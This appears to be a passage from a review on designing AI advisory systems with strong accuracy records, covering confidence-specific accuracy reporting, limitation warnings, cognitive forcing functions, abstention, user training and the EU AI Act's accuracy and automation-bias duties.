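None of these studies varied both what users believed about a language model and how much doubt it expressed. The medical search engine had a made-up name, the trivia agents had nicknames, and the geography questions came with an anonymous "AI agent". Hiding the models' names kept people's existing opinions from affecting the results, but the conjecture is about those opinions. A hedge from a widely praised new model might have less effect than the same hedge from an unnamed one.

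An experiment could show all participants the same medical answers, some of them hedged, and tell one group that the system had scored 95% on similar questions and another that it had scored 70%. For the hedges to be informative, the researchers would have to put them mainly on wrong answers and use practice questions to show participants how often hedged answers were right. If the 95% score then made people more willing to accept a hedged answer, they would be making the mistake that the conjecture describes.

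## Designing advisory systems for models with a strong record

Besides choosing a graph, designers decide what users learn about a model's record, when they see a prediction and whether they see one at all. The evidence on these choices is mixed. Among the 22 studies they reviewed, Raees and Papangelis count seven in which a design measure improved appropriate reliance, five in which it made reliance worse and six with no clear effect. Most of the experiments below used systems that were right about three-quarters of the time, so their results may not carry over to an excellent model.

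### Reporting accuracy for cases like this one

Suppose a model that screens patients for a disease is 95% accurate. Out of 1,000 cases, it has high confidence in 900 and gets 891 of them right, which is 99%. It has low confidence in the other 100 and gets 59 right. The overall figure of 95% greatly overstates the model's accuracy on the low-confidence cases, which contain 41 of the 50 errors. A designer could instead display the model's accuracy on cases as uncertain as the current one, so a doctor looking at a low-confidence case would see "right in 59% of cases like this."

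How much this helps depends on how accurate the doctor is on the uncertain cases. If she is right on 75% of them, she should keep her own answers there and follow the model elsewhere. The number of right answers would rise from 950 to 966, removing about a third of the errors. But if she also gets only 59% of them right, choosing at random between her answer and the model's gains nothing. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they showed people confidence scores, which did not significantly improve their decisions. People seldom disagreed with the model when its confidence was high, and when it was low their own answers were no better than the model's. Showing how well people do on the same uncertain cases without the model would therefore help.

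A developer needs enough uncertain cases to estimate the model's accuracy on them reliably. The table gives the margin of error around an accuracy of 59%, and the total number of past cases needed if one in ten is uncertain.

| Uncertain cases | Margin of error | All past cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | 200 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 1,000 |
| 400 | ±5 points | 4,000 |

Even 20 cases can be worth reporting. If the model were 95% accurate on uncertain cases, it would have less than a 1 in 300,000 chance of getting 12 or fewer of 20 right. A score of 12 therefore shows that the overall record doesn't apply to uncertain cases, although 20 cases are too few to distinguish 59% accuracy from 75%. For numerical predictions with bell-shaped errors, 50 past cases are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 20%.

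Finer groups describe the current case better but contain fewer past cases. A designer can go further and show users the most similar past cases with their outcomes. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) calculated how confident a user would be if she judged a prediction by these cases. On three of four data sets, this estimate mostly did better than the model's own confidence on a measure of ranking. It did worse when the calculation ignored how similar the cases were, and a single similar case may provide too little evidence. No users took part, so we don't know whether analysts would weigh the cases this way.

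The choice of groups also matters. In Papantonis and Belle's salary experiment, the accuracy figures depended on the model's answer rather than its uncertainty. None of the experiments covered here gave people an accuracy figure for predictions as uncertain as the one in front of them, so only arithmetic supports this measure so far.

### Warning users about limitations

Developers could also tell users in general terms where a model fails. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning with 418 people in the UK, who judged a system that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The system was good, and would score a melanoma higher than a harmless mole about 95% of the time.

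Each participant saw 15 predictions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the prediction. The reliability score was low when the picture was unlike the training data. Before starting, some participants saw no examples, while others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or one of each. A final group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a lot.

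The warning had a small effect on how far people trusted individual predictions and no reliable effect on their trust in the system as a whole. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction, but this depends on the measure. The five sets of cases explained about 6% of the variation in trust in individual predictions, and the introductions explained another 5%. The sets explained 31% of the variation in the distance between a person's trust and the model's performance, and the introductions explained 3%. The larger effect of the sets on this measure is partly automatic, because the model performed better on some sets than on others, so the distance would have differed between sets even if everyone had given identical ratings.

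The experiment measured trust, not reliance, so it can't show whether the warning would have stopped anyone from following a wrong prediction. The warning also didn't identify which of the 15 predictions it applied to. Knowing that blurred pictures cause errors is useful only to someone who can tell when a picture is blurred.

### Showing that past uncertainty was right

A good record of accuracy is little evidence that a model's probabilities or interval widths are right, so users may reasonably discount them. A designer can remove this reason by reporting how the model's stated uncertainty compared with actual outcomes. Next to Alice's two peaks, the pricing model could show that of 100 past cars with two equal peaks, 52 sold near the upper one, 46 near the lower one and 2 somewhere else. She would then know that the car is unlikely to sell for a price between the peaks.

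These reports should also separate cases where the model is certain from cases where it is uncertain. As with prediction sets, the overall figure can be correct even when the intervals for uncertain cases are too short.

In their second photograph experiment, Li and colleagues combined feedback with a simpler message about whether the confidence scores were too high, too low or about right. For the well-calibrated system, this made almost no difference. The advice improved people's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points with the message and feedback, and by 11.9 without them (p = 0.72). Most people had apparently taken the scores at face value anyway.

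For the overconfident system, the rate of misuse (following wrong advice) fell from 41% to 32%, but the rate of disuse (rejecting good advice) rose from 73% to 80%. The example in the message may have contributed to the rise in disuse. To explain overconfidence, the message described an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the system's real gap was 10, so anyone who took the example as a guide would have corrected too much.

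Li and colleagues think the real solution is to calibrate the scores, and a developer who knows the scores are 10 points too high can often correct them before users see them. The report of past performance is then evidence that the scores are right, and users don't have to correct anything. It may help to give counts instead of percentages. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) cites a study in which people's trust was better calibrated when they saw confidence as a frequency, although their decisions were no more accurate. The system in the photograph task was right only 70% of the time, so it is unclear whether evidence of calibration would make people heed an excellent model's uncertainty.

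### Making users think before they see the answer

People can follow a prediction without considering it. Designers have tried to prevent this with *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt a quick decision and make the user think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them. In one, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

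The analysis covered 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence score when the AI was uncertain. Others worked without help. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

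| Design | Right, all meals | Right, when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing function | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing functions made people follow fewer wrong suggestions, but on meals where the suggestion was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had never seen a suggestion. None of the three forcing functions worked significantly better than the others. Adding the confidence score to an immediate suggestion also made no significant difference.

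Overall accuracy barely changed. Since people did 19 points better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right, by about 5 points according to the averages in the table. If these effects stayed the same for other models, forcing functions would reduce accuracy once a model was right more than about 80% of the time. With the 95% accurate screening model, they would reduce it by nearly 4 points. This is only a rough guide, because the 5-point loss comes from rounded averages and could be due to chance, but it suggests that making people reflect on every case could be a poor idea when the model is excellent.

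The same arithmetic supports using forcing functions for uncertain cases. On the tenth of cases where the screening model is right 59% of the time, they would raise accuracy by nearly 5 points. Limiting them to those cases would also save time, since a 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to 100 cases if it applies to all of them, but only 5 minutes if it applies to the ten uncertain ones. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports that Rastogi and colleagues tried something similar, adjusting the time people had for each decision according to the AI's confidence. A wait that appears only when the model is uncertain also draws attention to the uncertainty, which would help people who never look at the display.

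Users may resent the extra work. People rated the systems with forcing functions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they did not find the task harder. They also liked and trusted these systems slightly less, though not significantly so. Across the experiment, the people who liked and trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so choosing an interface by user ratings may encourage overreliance.

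The benefit may also depend on personality. Buçinca and colleagues asked people how much they enjoyed demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions helped people find the ingredient to remove whether or not they enjoyed such work. But only those who enjoyed it became significantly better at the complete task, which also required choosing the best replacement (from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for the others).

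Asking people to answer before they see a model's prediction may make them cling to their own answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions and then saw the prediction of an AI whose reported accuracy was about 76%. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, and explanations of the prediction did not raise it further. They would have done much better by accepting every prediction. But everyone answered first, so the experiment can't show whether doing so lowered their final accuracy. It was also small, with about 27 participants, judging by the reported statistics.

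### Withholding uncertain predictions

A system can also withhold a prediction when its uncertainty is too high, which researchers call *abstention*. If the screening model abstained on its 100 uncertain cases, its remaining advice would be right 99% of the time. Users who followed that advice without checking would seldom go wrong, so the overreliance that the conjecture describes would do little damage.

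When a model withholds its uncertain predictions, users lose any useful information in them. In the rent example, the more skilled user would do better without the wide predictions than by following them completely, but she would lose accuracy if she had been using them well. The novice would do far worse without them, because her own errors are $600 and even blind deference would reduce them to $250. A rule for abstaining should therefore account for how well the user can do alone.

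Abstention would also hide the two peaks from Alice, who can use them because she knows about the collision. The designer might show her the curve and withhold only the misleading $20,000 figure.

When a system sometimes withholds advice, people may also respond differently to the advice it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as picking a credit card or a retirement plan. For each decision, they chose an option, usually saw advice from an AI and could then change their choice. About half worked with a system that always gave advice. The others read that their system would give advice only when it was likely to help, and it displayed "No advice available" on two of decisions three to six.

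For the last two decisions, everyone received advice to pick a good option they had not chosen. The table shows how often they accepted the advice. "Experts" are the people who rated their own financial skills highly, about a quarter of the sample.

| | System always advised | System sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between experts and the others (p = 0.016 in the main analysis), although the decline among the others could be due to chance. Experts with the abstaining system were also more likely to end up with a good option. The effect seemed to depend only on people's opinion of their own skills, because how well they actually chose without advice did not change it.

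Abstention seems to have kept experts from losing interest in the advice. Among experts whose first choice was poor, acceptance started at about the same level with both systems (57% and 61%). Later it fell to 41% with the system that always advised but rose to 67% with the one that abstained. Experts also found the abstaining system's advice less of a burden (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6).

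Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference in acceptance to the lighter burden, but by their own estimate it explains only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point increase among experts. They also asked about the burden after people had made their decisions, so accepting more advice could have made it seem lighter. On two occasions, the system that always advised told people to switch to another good option even though their first choice had been fine. The researchers found no sign that these pointless suggestions discouraged experts, but the suggestions make the comparison harder to interpret.

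The AI's advice in this experiment was always correct, but participants could not know this because they saw no track record and never learned which options were good. The system also abstained at random rather than when it was uncertain. The results therefore show how people react to missing advice, but not whether abstention prevents them from following bad predictions. If abstention makes specialists more willing to accept the advice the system does give, the designer has to be sure that it abstains in the right cases.

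### Training people on uncertain cases

Users of an excellent model see few of its errors, so they learn little from everyday use about when to doubt it. With the screening model, someone who practises on ten random cases has a 35% chance of seeing no uncertain ones, and she would need about 200 cases to see 20. A designer can reduce this to 40 cases by choosing them so that half are uncertain and giving the right answer after each one.

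But the model would get only about 79% of those practice cases right, and people judge a model by the performance they see. The designer has to explain how the cases were chosen, or users may conclude that the model is mediocre and follow its confident predictions too rarely.

People need to see the right answers to learn how much to trust a model. Ventura and colleagues found that people's trust did not become better calibrated over 15 skin pictures, but those people were never told which predictions were correct. In the betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues, people saw every outcome and used the confidence scores almost perfectly. Feedback should also show people how well they perform on uncertain cases. The tutorial in *Knowing About Knowing* corrected people's view of their overall ability, but *Are You Really Sure?* points out that to rely on the AI sensibly, people must compare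 themselves with it case by case. A doctor may be better than the model overall at recognizing one disease but worse on blurred scans.

Training could fail by changing how willing people are to follow the model without improving their judgment of when to follow it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which richer information had this effect. The experiment used no training, but its results show what to measure. The 240 participants each looked at 16 used-car listings and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had judged each car once from its photographs, once from its specifications and once from both together. The verdict based on both served as the advice and was right for 75% of the cars.

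Some people saw only the combined verdict. Others also saw the two separate verdicts, an explanation or both.

| Interface | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% |
| With explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

People made more correct decisions with the richest interface than with the plainest because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right. They followed correct advice 12.8 percentage points more often than wrong advice, only slightly more than the 11.6-point difference with the plainest interface. Every group would have done better by accepting all the advice.

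Showing the separate verdicts made people more likely to accept the advice when the two verdicts agreed, but made no difference when they disagreed. The experiment used cars chosen so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. In a real system, disagreement would often mean that the advice was less reliable, and ignoring it would be a more serious mistake.

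Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict and what it means for the system's reliability. They have not tested these changes. Designers could show what a conflict means for reliability by giving the system's accuracy on past cars with conflicting verdicts.

When a model is right 95% of the time, users' overall accuracy would be an even worse test of user training, because almost anything that makes people follow the model more will raise their accuracy. A designer should instead check whether users follow right predictions more often than wrong ones in cases where the model is uncertain.

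### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will soon require developers of high-risk systems to report a track record. These systems include those that banks use to assess credit and employers use to choose staff. Under Articles 13 and 15, the provider of such a system must declare its accuracy in the instructions for deployers, the organizations that use it. Under Article 14, the provider must also enable the people who oversee the system to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

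These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for many systems, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, National Law Review reports. They will start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

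The two duties can work against each other. In the speed-dating experiments, people followed a model more after reading that it was 90% or 95% accurate. If a hospital tells its doctors that the screening model is 95% accurate and then warns them about automation bias, it encourages them to rely on the model and then discourages them, without showing them which predictions to doubt. Suppose the warning leads a doctor who is right 75% of the time to replace a random tenth of the model's answers with her own. Overall accuracy would fall from 95% to 93%. If she replaced the uncertain tenth instead, it would rise to 96.6%.

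Article 13 of the Act also requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy, and low model confidence is one of them. A provider could therefore improve the declaration by giving an accuracy of 99% for confident predictions and 59% for uncertain ones. But the instructions go to the hospital, and a doctor may never read them. The figure for uncertain cases will help her only if the hospital or the provider displays it next to the prediction.
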